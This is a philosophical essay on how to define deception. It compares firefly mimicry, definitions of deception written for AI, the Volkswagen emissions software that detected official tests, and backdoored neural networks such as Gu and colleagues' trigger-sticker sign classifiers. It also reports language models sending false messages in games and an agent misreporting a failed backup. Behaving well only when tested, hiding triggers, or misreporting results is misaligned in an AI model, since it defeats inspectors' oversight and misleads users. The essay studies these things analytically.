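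This gives a principled way to distinguish the planted spam filter from the one that acquired its exception by accident. The accidental filter may match the planted one on every input, but nobody built its accuracy on clean inputs to get a faulty product past the engineer. The planted filter's accuracy has the functions of sorting the company's mail and keeping the engineer from rejecting the filter. It is less clear whether the bad outputs have a deceptive function. If the supplier wanted to deliver fraudulent invoices, letting them into the inbox has the function of making employees trust them. If it only wanted to deliver advertisements for pills, the backdoor has the function of delivering them, which requires no false belief.

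A drawback of this answer is that it makes deception depend on history. The first *Photuris* female whose flash happened to resemble a *Photinus* answer, and who ate the male it attracted, did not deceive him by this definition, because natural selection had not yet favoured the flash for that effect. Similarly, an inspector who could examine every weight in both filters could not tell which was deceptive without also knowing how each came about.

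### What counts as being misinformed

Critics have objected that the definition does not say what a "misinformative state" is. If it means a false belief, and insects have no beliefs, then nothing can deceive an insect. If it means a state in which some false possibility has become more probable, as in Skyrms's measure, the definition includes cases that are not deception. For example, monarch and viceroy butterflies look alike and both taste unpleasant. A bird that sees a monarch becomes more likely to expect a viceroy, but it correctly leaves the butterfly alone.

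Artiga and Paternotte (2023), in *Deception as Mimicry*, respond by requiring a false *representational* state, meaning any state that is about something and can be accurate or inaccurate, even in a simple animal. They add that the deceiver must cause this state by being a partial copy of something else, which they call the model. A *Photuris* flash copies a *Photinus* flash, and a liar's sentence copies what an honest person would say. The copy must be partial because a perfect copy of a bee, for example, would be a bee rather than a mimic.

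This account fits a backdoored network well. The planted filter gives the same verdicts as a sound filter on every clean input and differs only where the trigger appears. Its verdicts lead the engineer to believe that the filter is sound, as a sound filter's would, but here the belief is false.

It is still unclear what the male firefly's state represents. If it means "mate", it is false when the flash comes from a predator. If it means "mate or predator", which is what the flash indicates, the state is true and nobody has deceived him. Artiga and Paternotte say a suitable theory of content has to rule out the second reading. Function may help here as well. Males respond to answering flashes because approaching mates produced offspring and approaching predators did not, so it is natural to say the state is supposed to occur when a mate is present. But the verdict on the fireflies then depends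 on a theory of representation at least as contested as the theory of deception.

The 2017 definition also covered cases where the victim merely fails to learn something. The later paper excludes them, in agreement with Mahon, who separates ignorance from error. A moth that blends into bark may leave a bird with the false impression that there is no prey nearby, or with no impression about prey at all. On this view, the moth deceives the bird only in the first case. The engineer who has never heard of backdoors may be more like the bird in the second.

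### Levels of deception in animals

A definition that covers sea dragons, fireflies and liars does little to distinguish them. Mitchell and Thompson proposed a framework of levels of animal deception in 1986, and Smith and colleagues adapt it to AI by reducing it to three levels.

*Passive* deception comes from what something is, not from anything it does on a given occasion. A stick insect, for example, can't stop looking like a twig. Smith and colleagues also apply the term to an image generator that is rewarded in training for producing pictures a second network can't tell from real ones.

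*Conditioned* deception responds to circumstances, but as a reflex or a habit. An opossum plays dead by reflex. A dog may whine at the door as though it needed to go out, then play in the garden, having learned only that whining opens the door. The animal framework puts these at different levels because the opossum's response is innate and the dog's is learned. Smith and colleagues merge them because all of a language model's behaviour comes from one or another stage of training, which leaves no obvious line between innate and learned.

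In *tactical* deception, the deceiver acts because of the effect he expects to have on someone else's mind. A poker player bluffs with a poor hand because he thinks his opponent will fold. If he thought she never folded, he would play differently. It can be hard to tell which level a behaviour belongs to, so Smith and colleagues suggest varying what the victim appears to believe to see whether the behaviour changes.

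The firefly's flash belongs at the same level as the opossum's behaviour. The backdoored spam filter has behaviours at two levels. Letting through a message with the trigger phrase resembles the opossum's behaviour, because a particular cue sets off a particular response. The accurate sorting that reassured the engineer is more like the stick insect's shape, because the filter sorts clean mail the same way for everybody, whether or not anyone is testing it.

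All three levels involve the function of misleading. The stick insect's shape, the opossum's collapse and the player's bluff all exist because they mislead, whether through selection or intention. Someone who accepts the functional definition can therefore call a planted backdoor deceptive without claiming that it resembles a bluff in any other way. Smith and colleagues warn against treating the two as the same when testing tools that look for deception inside a network, since nobody knows in advance whether reflexes and tactics look alike there.

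### Definitions written for AI

Several researchers have tried to define deception in AI as biologists did in fireflies, using *behavioural definitions*, which mention no belief or desire of the AI. Some of these definitions come from the study of animals. In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) adapt one that Mitchell published in 1986. It says that deception occurs when three conditions hold: an organism R registers something, Y, from an organism S; S benefits when R responds to Y in a way that is appropriate because Y means that X is the case; and X is not the case. For a language model, they count anything that serves the instructions in its prompt as a benefit.

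Eighteen models were tested on simple two-player games. In the main game, the model picked A or B and sent the other player a free-text message, and then the other player picked. The model scored if the choices matched, and the other player scored if they differed. A model that had picked A could gain by writing that it had picked B. The prompt contained no instruction to mislead anyone.

Taylor and Bergen counted a false message as deception only if it was also useful, so they compared the main game with versions in which a false message would gain nothing, for example because the other player had already chosen. Every model sent false messages in at least some conditions, and the models generally did so more often when it could benefit them. This is some evidence that they don't send false messages at a fixed rate. It doesn't show that they represented what the other player would think,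 but the definition doesn't require that.

The survey *AI Deception* (Park and colleagues, 2023) defines deception without mentioning signals. An AI system deceives, on this definition, if it regularly produces false beliefs in others to bring about some result other than getting at the truth. One of the survey's cases is CICERO, which Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy and meant to be largely honest with its partners. Park and colleagues say that readers need not take the phrase "as a way of promoting" an outcome literally, though it sounds like a reference to the system's purposes.

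Dung (2025), in *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, explicitly requires goals for deception but sets a low bar for having them. A system has the minimal capacity to deceive if it can behave in ways that cause false beliefs or prevent true ones, and does so because this serves its goals. A system has a goal if describing it as having that goal helps to explain or predict its behavior. An opossum that plays dead seems to qualify, with survival as its goal, and so does a *Photuris* female.

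Dung then describes five dimensions along which such systems differ: skilfulness, learning, inclination to deceive, explicitness and situational awareness. Explicitness concerns whether the system has explicit internal representations, and situational awareness concerns how much information it has about its own circumstances. This lets him call a simple reflex deceptive without equating it with a con man's deception. The firefly would score high on skilfulness and low on most of the other dimensions.

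### Measuring deception by its effect on the victim

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, does not require a deceiver to have goals, even in a thin sense. He argues that a system that can persuade people to buy a harmful product, or to connect it to other computers, is dangerous regardless of its internal states. It is also hard to establish what a language model believes or wants, and sometimes no human's intentions can stand in for the model's. For example, a model can invent a slander about a real person without anyone intending it to.

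On his definition, a statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move the listener's beliefs further from those she would endorse under *semi-ideal conditions*, where she has seen all the publicly available information that bears on the question and has had enough time to think. Suppose she gives a claim a probability of 0.7 and would give it 0.8 under those conditions. A statement that lowers her estimate to 0.6 is deceptive, and so is one that raises it to 0.95, because both are further from 0.8 than 0.7 is.

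Tarsney compares people's beliefs with what they would believe if they were informed, rather than with the truth, so that well-meant deception still counts as deception. For example, a health chatbot might hide evidence about the side effects of vaccines because it would lead some people to conclude, mistakenly, that vaccines are unsafe. A definition based only on whether people ended up with true beliefs might count this as honest. Under Tarsney's definition, it is deceptive if those people would have reached a different view after seeing all the evidence.

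A true statement can also be deceptive. His example is a politician who says that some people may have to pay higher taxes under her plan, when she knows that everyone will.

The definition gives odd results when secrets are involved. Suppose a company's directors have secretly decided to close an office, and all the public evidence suggests it will stay open. The company's chatbot, which has access to the directors' files, tells a worker there that it will close. Her belief is now true, but it is further from what a careful study of the public evidence would have led her to believe, so the chatbot's truthful statement counts as deceptive. Tarsney could reply that the information became available once the chatbot disclosed it. But then a false statement about a secret might also count as information, and he would need a way to discount it. Since a backdoor is secret by design, this problem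 limits how much the definition can settle about backdoored networks.

Chen and colleagues (2025), in a later survey also called *AI Deception*, return to the animal model. A signaller sends a signal, and the receiver forms a belief and acts. The signal is deceptive if the action benefits or could benefit the signaller, the action is reasonable given the receiver's belief, and that belief is out of line with the signaller's own. Chen and colleagues present this as a definition that needs no intention, and it doesn't mention one. But its last condition depends on what the signaller believes, so it isn't strictly behavioural, and applying it to a firefly would require saying what the firefly believes.

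### Honest errors

Thormann argues that behavioural definitions count some honest mistakes as deception. In his example, Mary believes it is Tuesday because her phone shows the wrong day, but it is Monday. She tells John to hurry for their Tuesday seminar, and he makes fun of her for not knowing the days of the week. She hates being laughed at, so she shows him her phone, and he comes to believe that it is Tuesday. Mary has moved John away from what he would believe with all the evidence, which satisfies Tarsney's definition. His false belief serves her goal of not being laughed at, so Thormann thinks she also satisfies Dung's definition.

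His example of a language model that wrongly tells a user a seahorse emoji exists works the same way. If the model's goal is approval from users, the user's false belief may serve that goal.

Tarsney can accept this result. He wants a stricter standard for AI output than the one people apply to each other, and a confident falsehood misleads its reader whatever produced it. On this view "deceptive" is close to "misleading", and calling the seahorse answer deceptive doesn't accuse the model of anything. The drawback is that the word no longer distinguishes an error that better training data would fix from one that somebody, or something, has a reason to preserve.

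Dung has a different answer, which Thormann reports and accepts. Dung agrees that for systems with beliefs, those beliefs matter more to deception than whether the victim's error is useful. But he intends his definition to describe a minimal capacity in systems that may not have beliefs, so it isn't meant to cover Mary. Thormann replies that language models may have states close enough to beliefs for the same problem to arise.

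Stressing the word "because" doesn't save Dung's definition, since it doesn't separate Mary from a poker player. Mary shows John the phone because it supports what she said, not because what she said is false. Similarly, the player doesn't bet because his hand is bad, since he would also like his opponent to fold when it is good. The difference is what each would do on learning the truth. Mary would apologise if somebody showed her a calendar, whereas the player already knows what he holds. The equivalent test for a language model would be to show it the official list of emoji and ask again. If it still answered that there is a seahorse emoji, its earlier answer would look less like an honest mistake, although it might only be a persistent habit.

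The functional definition handles the emoji fairly well. If training favoured the model's habit of answering factual questions because the answers were mostly true, a false answer is a misfire, like the capuchin's response to a shadow. But training may have favoured answers that pleased people. Their function is then to please, and some will do so by giving people false beliefs, for example that their business plan is excellent. There may be no definite answer to whether misleading people is part of that function or a side effect.

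Chen and colleagues try to use evidence about patterns to distinguish deceptive errors from other errors. They treat an error as deceptive only if it becomes more likely as it becomes more useful to the system, recurs reliably in similar situations, and demonstrably changes what the receiver believes and does. A made-up reference that happens to impress one user fails this test. The seahorse answer might meet the recurrence requirement, because the model could give it to everyone who asks, but there is no sign that it becomes more common when it is more useful to the model. The test needs many observations, so it can't classify a single answer.

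*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for language models that carry out tasks with software tools, counts an agent's report to the user as deceptive if it materially misleads them about the task, what the agent did, or the result, judged against a log of what happened. Failing a task does not by itself count as deception, and neither does a false report based on a corrupted tool result that the agent had no reason to doubt. Silence counts as concealment only if the agent knew the missing fact and leaving it out would give the user a false impression.

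"Knew" and "reason to doubt" can have a modest meaning for an agent of this kind, even though they look like the mental vocabulary that behavioural definitions were supposed to avoid. The log lists everything the agent has read, so a judge can treat a fact as known if it appeared there in plain terms. An agent that reports a successful backup after its tool returned an error message has misled the user about something in its own log. This approach works for what an agent reads during a task but not for what a network learned in training, such as a false belief about an emoji or a response to a trigger phrase, because neither appears in any log.

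## Diesel emissions software: a device built to mislead inspectors

On 18 September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a notice accusing Volkswagen of breaking the Clean Air Act with software in its diesel cars. The software read a few sensors and chose between two ways of running the emission controls, without using a neural network. The case helps with the question of who deceives whom because Volkswagen later admitted in detail what the software was for.

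### How the cars passed

A manufacturer cannot sell a new car model in the United States without a certificate from the EPA. To get one, it must submit results from a published laboratory test, in which a car follows a fixed pattern of speeds on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays put. The test measures nitrogen oxides (NOx) and other pollutants. The manufacturer must also describe and justify every device that changes how the emission controls work.

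In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, Volkswagen said that its engineers were designing a diesel engine for the American market in 2006 when their supervisors realised that it could not both meet the NOx limits due in 2007 and attract enough buyers. The engineers therefore wrote software to detect when a car was undergoing the official test. They knew what to look for because the test's speed pattern was public. The software's cues included steering wheel position, speed, how long the engine had been running and barometric pressure, according to the EPA notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. The software let the emission controls work fully during a test, so that the car met the limit, and cut them back on the road.

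According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the 2.0-litre cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx in normal driving and the 3.0-litre cars up to nine times, and Volkswagen sold about 590,000 affected vehicles. The plea agreement gives slightly lower figures of about 585,000 vehicles and emissions "sometimes 35 times higher" than the standard. In January 2017, the company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, plus $1.5 billion to settle civil claims.

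The cars reverse the pattern of the backdoored spam filter, because they polluted by default and limited their emissions properly only under test conditions.

### The company and its software

One claim is that Volkswagen used the software to deceive the regulators, and the other is that the software itself deceived them.

The first claim clearly satisfies the traditional definition. Regulators falsely believed that the cars met the standard. The supervisors knew that the cars didn't, and that the company would get no certificates if it disclosed the software. When lower-level engineers objected in 2006, one supervisor approved the software anyway and told them, in effect, not to get caught. Volkswagen admitted that its supervisors and other employees had "agreed to deceive" regulators and customers. Any philosopher who doubts that a company can have beliefs of its own can read "Volkswagen"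 as shorthand for these people.

The case also meets the evidence requirement, that the victim's false belief must rest on evidence the deceiver brought about. The laboratory readings were accurate, since the cars did emit little NOx on the rollers. But the engineers had designed the cars so that these readings did not reflect emissions on the road, and the regulators concluded, as the company wanted, that the cars were clean there too.

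The requirement gives an odd result for some of the people involved, though. In 2012, engineers used a document to explain the software to two supervisors, each of whom told them to destroy it. Destroying a document removes evidence and supplies none, so someone who had done only that would not have deceived the regulators under this requirement. But in 2014, both supervisors joined in a decision to hide the software from the regulators while appearing to cooperate, and company employees then blamed the high road emissions on driving patterns and technical problems. By then the company was also deceiving people in the ordinary way, by making false statements.

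The second claim, that the software itself deceived inspectors, fails under the traditional definition because the software had no intention to mislead anyone. The evidence requirement only adds a condition to that definition, so the software is still excluded, even though it produced the misleading readings more directly than any of the engineers did.

Still, unlike the spam filter, the software had an internal setting that depended on whether a test seemed to be under way. Its behaviour doesn't support calling this setting a belief that somebody was watching. In 2012, parts began to fail in some customers' cars, and the engineers suspected that the cars had been staying in test mode on ordinary roads, which strained the exhaust system. If they were right, the cars were keeping their emissions down when no inspector was present. The engineers changed the software so that each car would start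 in road mode, and they added a check for steering wheel movement, because nobody turns the wheel on a dynamometer.

A regulator who knew everything about the software would have got the same clean reading from the official speed pattern as one who suspected nothing. This makes the software a case of conditioned deception.

### Where a device gets its function

Under Artiga and Paternotte's functional definition of deception, the thing that misleads doesn't need beliefs or intentions, and an artefact's function comes from its maker's purpose. This leaves open whose purpose counts when the designer, manufacturer and user want different things from the object.

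Artiga, in *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, proposes two conditions for deciding whether an effect is an object's function. The first is that somebody with control over the object designs it, produces it or intends to use it for that effect. The second is that people have reproduced objects of that kind partly because they had that effect. He thinks that meeting either is probably enough, but that the clearest cases meet both. A hammer meets both. An amulet against the evil eye meets only the first, because it has never warded off anything. A totem pole that strengthens a tribe's sense of identity, without anyone intending it to, meets only the second.

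The word "control" means that thinking about an object is not enough to give it a function. Artiga cannot turn the Eiffel Tower into a giant bird's nest just by deciding in his living room that this is its purpose. But control can be slight, and he thinks that moving an object may be enough. The designer's intention also doesn't always determine an object's function. The inventor of the adhesive on Post-it notes was trying to make a very strong glue, and the notes got their present function from the people who went on to make and use them.

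Volkswagen's software meets both conditions. Engineers wrote it to get cars through the test, and the company kept it in later models because it worked. On Artiga's view, a new invention can have a function from the start, as the first zip did, so the software had a misleading function even in the first car that carried it. Firefly flashes, by contrast, needed a history of selection before they had a function.

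An object can also have a function and fail to perform it. If a car stayed in test mode on the road, its software was malfunctioning, even though the car polluted less than one whose software worked.

The misleading function belonged to the switch that made the software run the emissions controls fully during tests and cut them back on the road. Cutting them back had ordinary commercial purposes. The 3.0-litre cars, for example, reduced NOx by injecting a mixture of urea and water into the exhaust. Using less of it on the road allowed a smaller tank, which left more luggage space, and longer intervals between services. None of these benefits required anybody to be mistaken. Running the controls fully wasn't misleading in itself either, since the test results would have been accurate if the cars had always done so.

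The switch was meant to mislead regulators, even if their false belief was only a means to selling cars. Most lies are a means to something else, and they are still meant to mislead.

American law calls such software a "defeat device", a term whose definition does not mention a purpose of misleading anyone. A design feature counts as one if it weakens the emission controls in normal use and the manufacturer cannot justify this, for example as protection against engine damage. A manufacturer could therefore install a defeat device because it had misread the rules. Regulators might end up with the same false belief, but the device would not have the function of causing it. Volkswagen's admissions about why it installed defeat devices establish deception, which the presence of the devices alone would not.

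### Does the decoy deceive the duck?

The software's switching was therefore deceptive on the functional definition. Saying that the software deceived the regulators is a further claim. Artiga and Paternotte define a deceptive *state*. When they discuss Bill Clinton's denial of sexual relations with an intern, they say that the statement had the function of producing a false belief, but they describe Clinton as the one who deceived those who believed it. Similarly, when a firefly's flash is deceptive, the firefly is the deceiver. With a decoy duck, the deceiver could be either the hunter who put it on the pond or the decoy itself.

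People talk as though artefacts deceive. They say that a decoy fooled the ducks or that a forged banknote fooled a cashier, and Artiga and Paternotte prefer definitions that respect such judgements where possible. The example of the anglerfish also supports this way of talking. An anglerfish has a small wriggling piece of tissue that attracts other fish because small wriggling things are usually food for them. According to *Defining Deception*, deception occurs when a trait breaks a relationship between a stimulus and the world that another organism has evolved to exploit, so the anglerfish's body deceives its prey. It is then hard to see why a painted wooden decoy cannot deceive a duck.

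A forged banknote can also mislead someone when no deceiver is around. Suppose a forger spends a note and dies, and the shopkeeper who accepted it, thinking it genuine, gives it to a customer as change. The customer is now mistaken about the note, but the shopkeeper has only made an honest error. A man can poison someone with a bottle he left behind before he died, and the forger likewise meant to mislead whoever ended up with the note. Under the traditional definition, he can therefore count as the deceiver, rather than the note.

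Much of the disagreement is about what kind of verb "deceive" is. If a woman opens a door with a key, we can say both that she opened it and that the key opened it. If she signs a promise with a pen, she has promised something and the pen has not. Someone who thinks that deceiving is just causing false beliefs by design will treat "deceive" like "open", and can say that both the software and its makers deceived the inspectors. Someone who thinks that deceiving involves an attitude to the truth will treat it like "promise", and will say that only the makers did.

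The example of a plastic garden rabbit makes the second view more attractive. Suppose a gardener buys the rabbit as an ornament, and a neighbour's dog stalks it. The dog has made a mistake, but the rabbit's function is decorative, so on the functional definition there is no deception. The gardener then moves the rabbit to the far end of the lawn to draw hawks away from her real rabbits. On Artiga's account of control, the plastic rabbit can then acquire the function of misleading hawks. If it is now a deceiver, it has become one even though only its position has changed. It seems more natural to say that the gardener has started to deceive hawks, using the plastic rabbit.

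Those who think artefacts can deceive might fairly reply that objects often get their functions from how people use them, as a stone becomes a paperweight when someone puts it on a pile of letters. But on this view, "the rabbit deceives the hawks" means little more than that someone is using the rabbit to deceive them.

If functions that come from another person's purpose can make a thing a deceiver, they may also make an honest person one. *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (2024) extends the functional definition to people, counting a person's behaviour as deceptive if and only if its function is to mislead, whether or not the person intends to deceive. Volkswagen marketed its cars as "clean diesel" and told its American dealers, as well as its customers, that the cars met the standards. Suppose a dealer believed this and repeated it to a buyer. He was a deceiver if his words took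 their function from the company that wrote the slogan, but not if they took it from his own aims. The second answer is fairer to him, since he was as much a victim as the buyer. But the software had no aims of its own, so the same reasoning would make it an instrument rather than a deceiver.

The software can still be described as deceptive. An inspector learns from that description which part of the car makes the laboratory result unreliable and why that part is there. The description also leaves all of the blame with the people who commissioned the software.

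### The inspection as the cue

The diesel software is a much clearer example of a misleading function than the spam filter because of what triggers its unusual behaviour. The spam filter's trigger is an odd phrase unrelated to testing, and it can get a message delivered without misleading the person who reads it.

The software in Volkswagen's cars lowered emissions when it detected an inspection. This did nothing for the driver, and the low laboratory reading helped Volkswagen only if regulators took it as a guide to the car's emissions on the road.

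The software would have depended just as much on a false belief if certification had been automatic. Suppose the regulators had installed a program that issued a certificate whenever the reading was below the limit. Nobody would have formed an opinion about a particular car, but the regulators would have trusted the program only because they thought laboratory readings were a good guide to road emissions. Their mistake would have been about the test in general instead of about one car model.

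Volkswagen's case illustrates this dependence. Researchers at West Virginia University measured three cars on the road, and two of them, both Volkswagens, emitted up to about 40 times the NOx allowed in the test. California's regulator, working with the EPA, spent much of 2014 and 2015 asking the company why, and the authorities eventually threatened not to certify the 2016 models. The software could still recognise the test and clean up the exhaust, but it was no longer any use to Volkswagen because the regulators had stopped believing that the test readings reflected the cars' emissions on the road.

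## A traffic-sign classifier that misreads signs carrying a sticker

The spam filter is an invented example, but Gu and colleagues built real networks with comparable backdoors for their 2017 paper. Each network found road signs in photographs taken from a car and sorted them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs, without distinguishing one speed limit from another. One network had no backdoor. Three others each had a backdoor with a different trigger, about the size of a Post-it note, at the bottom of the sign: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower. The backdoor was meant to make the network label a stop sign carrying the trigger as a speed-limit sign.

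| Percentage of signs | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop signs labelled correctly | 89.7 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
| Clean speed-limit signs labelled correctly | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Clean warning signs labelled correctly | 91.0 | 93.3 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| Average accuracy on clean signs | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| Stop signs with the trigger labelled "speed limit" | – | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

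Average accuracy alone would have given an inspector little reason to reject any of the three backdoored networks, and the flower network did slightly better than the network without a backdoor. Checking each kind of sign separately might have made the inspector hesitate over the bomb network, which misread almost a quarter of speed-limit signs without stickers, about twice the rate of the network without a backdoor.

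Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it. The backdoored network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence. They trained another network to give signs with a yellow square a random wrong label. It labelled only 1.3 percent of those signs correctly, compared with 82.0 percent for a network without the backdoor.

These networks could only locate signs and choose among three labels, while many current models are much larger and can answer questions about a street scene in sentences.

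### Who reads the label

Nobody came to a false belief in the Post-it note experiment, because the people who read the label "speed limit" had put the note on the stop sign themselves.

Gu and colleagues were worried about a self-driving car that fails to stop at a junction. In such a car, the network's label for the sign goes to a control program, and perhaps no person ever sees it. A passenger who looks up will see the stop sign and notice that her car isn't slowing down, which will alarm her but not mislead her. A driver on the other road may wrongly believe that the car will stop, but her belief comes from the rules of the road, and she would have held it whatever label the network produced.

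Suppose instead that the car has a human driver and shows the signs it has recognised on the dashboard. If the driver missed the stop sign and trusts the display, she will believe she has just passed a speed-limit sign. The network and its output are the same in both cars, but only the second has a victim in the ordinary sense.

The only other possible victim in the self-driving car is the control program. The traditional definition presumably excludes it, because a victim must be capable of having beliefs. Other philosophers are more permissive. Fallis and Lewis (2019), in a footnote to *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, suggest that we might even want to talk about deceiving simple machines. Artiga and Paternotte require a false state that is about something, which could include a record in a computer.

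Whether the car has such a record depends on its design. A control program might keep a list of nearby signs and use it to set the car's speed, plan its route and update a map. An entry reading "speed limit" at that junction would then be a false statement about a sign. But if the label "stop" only applies the brakes, it is closer to a command than a report, and someone who arranged for the wrong command would have done something more like sabotaging the brakes than lying.

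### What the label is for

The label's function also depends on how the car uses the label. Whoever planted the backdoor presumably wants the car to drive through the junction and may not care what any record shows. The label could still have a misleading function, because a false belief can be a means to something else, as it was for the diesel software. If the car keeps a list of signs, the backdoor gets the car through the junction by putting a false entry in the list, so the triggered label has the function of misinforming the control program. If the label acts directly on the brakes, its function is only to cause an action.

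This makes the functional verdict depend on a detail of the car that whoever planted the backdoor may not know. That detail also matters little to anyone at the junction, since the car is equally dangerous either way.

The network that gives random wrong labels is further from deception. Gu and colleagues describe the attack's goal as reducing accuracy when the trigger is present, and an attacker with that goal doesn't need anyone to believe anything in particular. The attack resembles sabotage, although one could argue that the network's function is to cause a false record, whatever its content.

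### Whether the network holds the contrary belief

People who call a backdoored classifier deceptive may be imagining that it recognises the stop sign and then reports something else. There is some evidence that it does recognise the sign, and the best of it comes from the network that gives random wrong labels. With three possible labels, a network that retained no information about the sign would still be right about a third of the time. This network was right 1.3 percent of the time, so its output must still depend on what the sign really is.

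Gu and colleagues also compared the average activity of neurons in the last of the network's layers that pick out visual features, with and without the sticker. Three groups of neurons were active only when the sticker was present, and the sticker did not affect the others. This suggests that the network processes the sign much as usual and detects the sticker separately, though averages over many images could hide differences on individual ones.

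But a system can respond to a fact without believing it. A lock that opened for every key except one would have to respond to the shape of that key, and nobody would say the lock had a belief about it. For the information to work as a belief, even in Thormann's thin sense, it would have to combine with different aims to produce different behaviour, and the classifier has nothing that functions as an aim.

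The network gives a stickered stop sign the same label as a genuine speed-limit sign, and it did so with 95 percent confidence for the sign in the photograph. If we treat that number as a degree of belief, the network believes it is looking at a speed-limit sign. It would then be making an honest mistake that somebody else arranged.

The two kinds of evidence conflict only if the network has a belief that they are evidence about. A simpler description is that the network has information about the sign and a rule connecting the sticker to an output. Such a network is not a deceiver under the traditional definition, Thormann's, or Ward and colleagues', all of which require an intention or something like one. Its triggered output is at most conditioned deception, and only if there is a person or system it could mislead.

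### What a pass tells the inspector

The classifier usually labels clean signs correctly, so any deception in those cases concerns what the inspector concludes about the network. Suppose she is choosing from a market in which 45 percent of classifiers are sound, 5 percent have backdoors and the rest are badly trained (these figures are invented).

| Network | Probability before the test | Chance of passing | Probability after a pass |
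|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Backdoored | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| Badly trained | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The overall chance of a pass is 0.45 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.525. Dividing each network's share by this total gives the last column. As with the spam filter, a pass raises the probabilities of a sound network and a backdoored one by the same factor, about 1.8, because both pass equally often. A sound network therefore remains nine times as probable as a backdoored one after the test.

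Suppose the network she tested does have a backdoor. By Skyrms's measure, the pass misinforms her, because it raises the probability of the false claim that the network is sound. Fallis and Lewis think this measure is too broad. In their example, a street performer hides a ball under one of three cups, and you turn one over and find nothing. The probability that the ball is under each remaining cup rises from a third to a half. Since this includes the other empty cup, you have been misinformed by Skyrms's measure, even though you have plainly learned something. Fallis and Lewis conclude that a signal misleads only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall.

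They accept the awkward consequence that, once male fireflies have adapted to the presence of predators, a predator's answering flash neither misleads nor deceives the male, because it only rules out an empty patch of grass. They allow that the flash is "sneaky". The network's pass on the inspector's test works in much the same way, except that it makes bad networks improbable without ruling them out. On this view, the pass leaves her unaware of the backdoor but doesn't deceive her.

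This conclusion depends on how one measures accuracy. Fallis and Lewis mention two rules and do not choose between them, because both give the same answer about the cups. They give different answers about the inspector:

- The logarithmic rule considers only the probability she gives to the truth. This rises from 0.05 to 0.09, so the pass brings her closer to the truth.
- The Brier rule adds up the squared distances between her probabilities and the facts, counting the true possibility as 1 and the others as 0. Before the test, the total is 0.45² + 0.95² + 0.5², or about 1.36. After it, the total is about 1.50, so the pass takes her further from the truth.

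The rules disagree because she began by thinking the network far more likely to be sound than backdoored, whereas the three cups began equally probable. They would still disagree if bad networks never passed the test. Her probabilities after a pass would then be 0.9 for sound and 0.1 for backdoored, and the Brier total would be 1.62. Fallis and Lewis ask how eliminating a false possibility could ever take anyone further from the truth. Someone who prefers the Brier rule can answer that most of the eliminated possibility's probability may move to another falsehood. That seems a reasonable worry here, since the inspector is now much more willing to put the network in a car.

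All of this assumes the inspector knows that backdoored networks pass as often as sound ones. An inspector who thinks any tampering would spoil the network's accuracy might give a backdoored network only a 0.1 chance of passing. After a pass, she would lower the probability of a backdoor from 0.05 to 0.01 and raise that of a sound network to 0.89. Under both rules, the pass has misled her. Fallis and Lewis similarly say that when firefly mimicry was new, the predators' flashes did mislead males, because an answer still made a mate much more probable than a predator. The same test report may therefore leave an inspector who understands backdoors merely ignorant of this one, while it misleads a less informed colleague.

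### Verdicts on the clean behaviour

The traditional definition concerns beliefs, not probabilities, so it matters what the inspector concludes. If she accepts any claim with a probability above 0.8, she now falsely believes that the network is sound. If she is more cautious, she may conclude only that the network reads ordinary signs well, which has a probability of 0.90 after the pass because it is true of both sound and backdoored networks. That conclusion is correct, so nobody has given her a false belief, and the planter has only kept her ignorant of the trigger.

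If the inspector does believe that the network is sound, someone might object that the planter did not cause this belief, because she would have formed it on the same evidence if he had delivered a sound network. He made the belief false by changing the network. Similarly, a thief who takes a woman's car while she is at work makes her belief that it is outside her house false, but he doesn't deceive her just by stealing it. He does deceive her if he leaves an identical car in its place so that she won't notice. The planter is like the thief who leaves the identical car, because he kept the network accurate on clean signs so that the inspector would find what she expected.

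The network itself does not deceive anyone in this way because, like the spam filter, it treats clean inputs the same whether or not anyone is testing it.

Under the functional definition, the network's accuracy on clean signs has a misleading function, as the planted spam filter's accuracy did. The earlier version of Artiga and Paternotte's definition covers both inspectors. Their later version, developed partly in reply to Fallis and Lewis, covers the inspector who concludes that the network is sound, but probably not her cautious colleague.

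Behavioural definitions can lead to different verdicts. Ward and colleagues' test counts even the cautious inspector as mistaken if she installs the network, as it did the engineer with the spam filter. But under Tarsney's definition, which uses the public evidence as its standard, the pass may not be deceptive. Because the trigger is secret, careful study of that evidence would give her a credence of 0.81 that the network is sound, the same credence the pass gives her.

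### A backdoor with no planter

The accidental version of the spam filter has real counterparts. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) defines a natural backdoor as a weakness in a network trained in the standard way on clean data. Applying one fixed change to any input makes the network misclassify it, although a person would still classify it correctly. The paper's examples include small image patches that resemble planted triggers, and a backdoor in a normally trained language model. The paper reports natural counterparts to most of the planted kinds it studied, and suggests that such weaknesses may be as inherent in networks as vulnerabilities are in ordinary software.

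An honestly trained classifier could happen to label stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs exactly as often as the backdoored one does. Under the traditional definition, there would be no deceiver in this case, because the supplier believes that the network is sound and does not intend to mislead anyone. The inspector's belief would be just as false, but it would be an ordinary mistake that the supplier shares.

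The answer is the same as before under definitions that ignore how the fault arose. Under Chisholm and Feehan's definition, which doesn't require intention, even the honest supplier deceives the inspector. The driver who trusts her dashboard display is no better off, and the display is deceptive under Tarsney's definition whatever caused the fault.

Skyrms's definition seems wrong here, because a supplier who regularly sold such networks in good faith would seem to satisfy it. The inspector would have refused the network if she had known about the trigger, so the honest supplier gains and she loses because she doesn't know.

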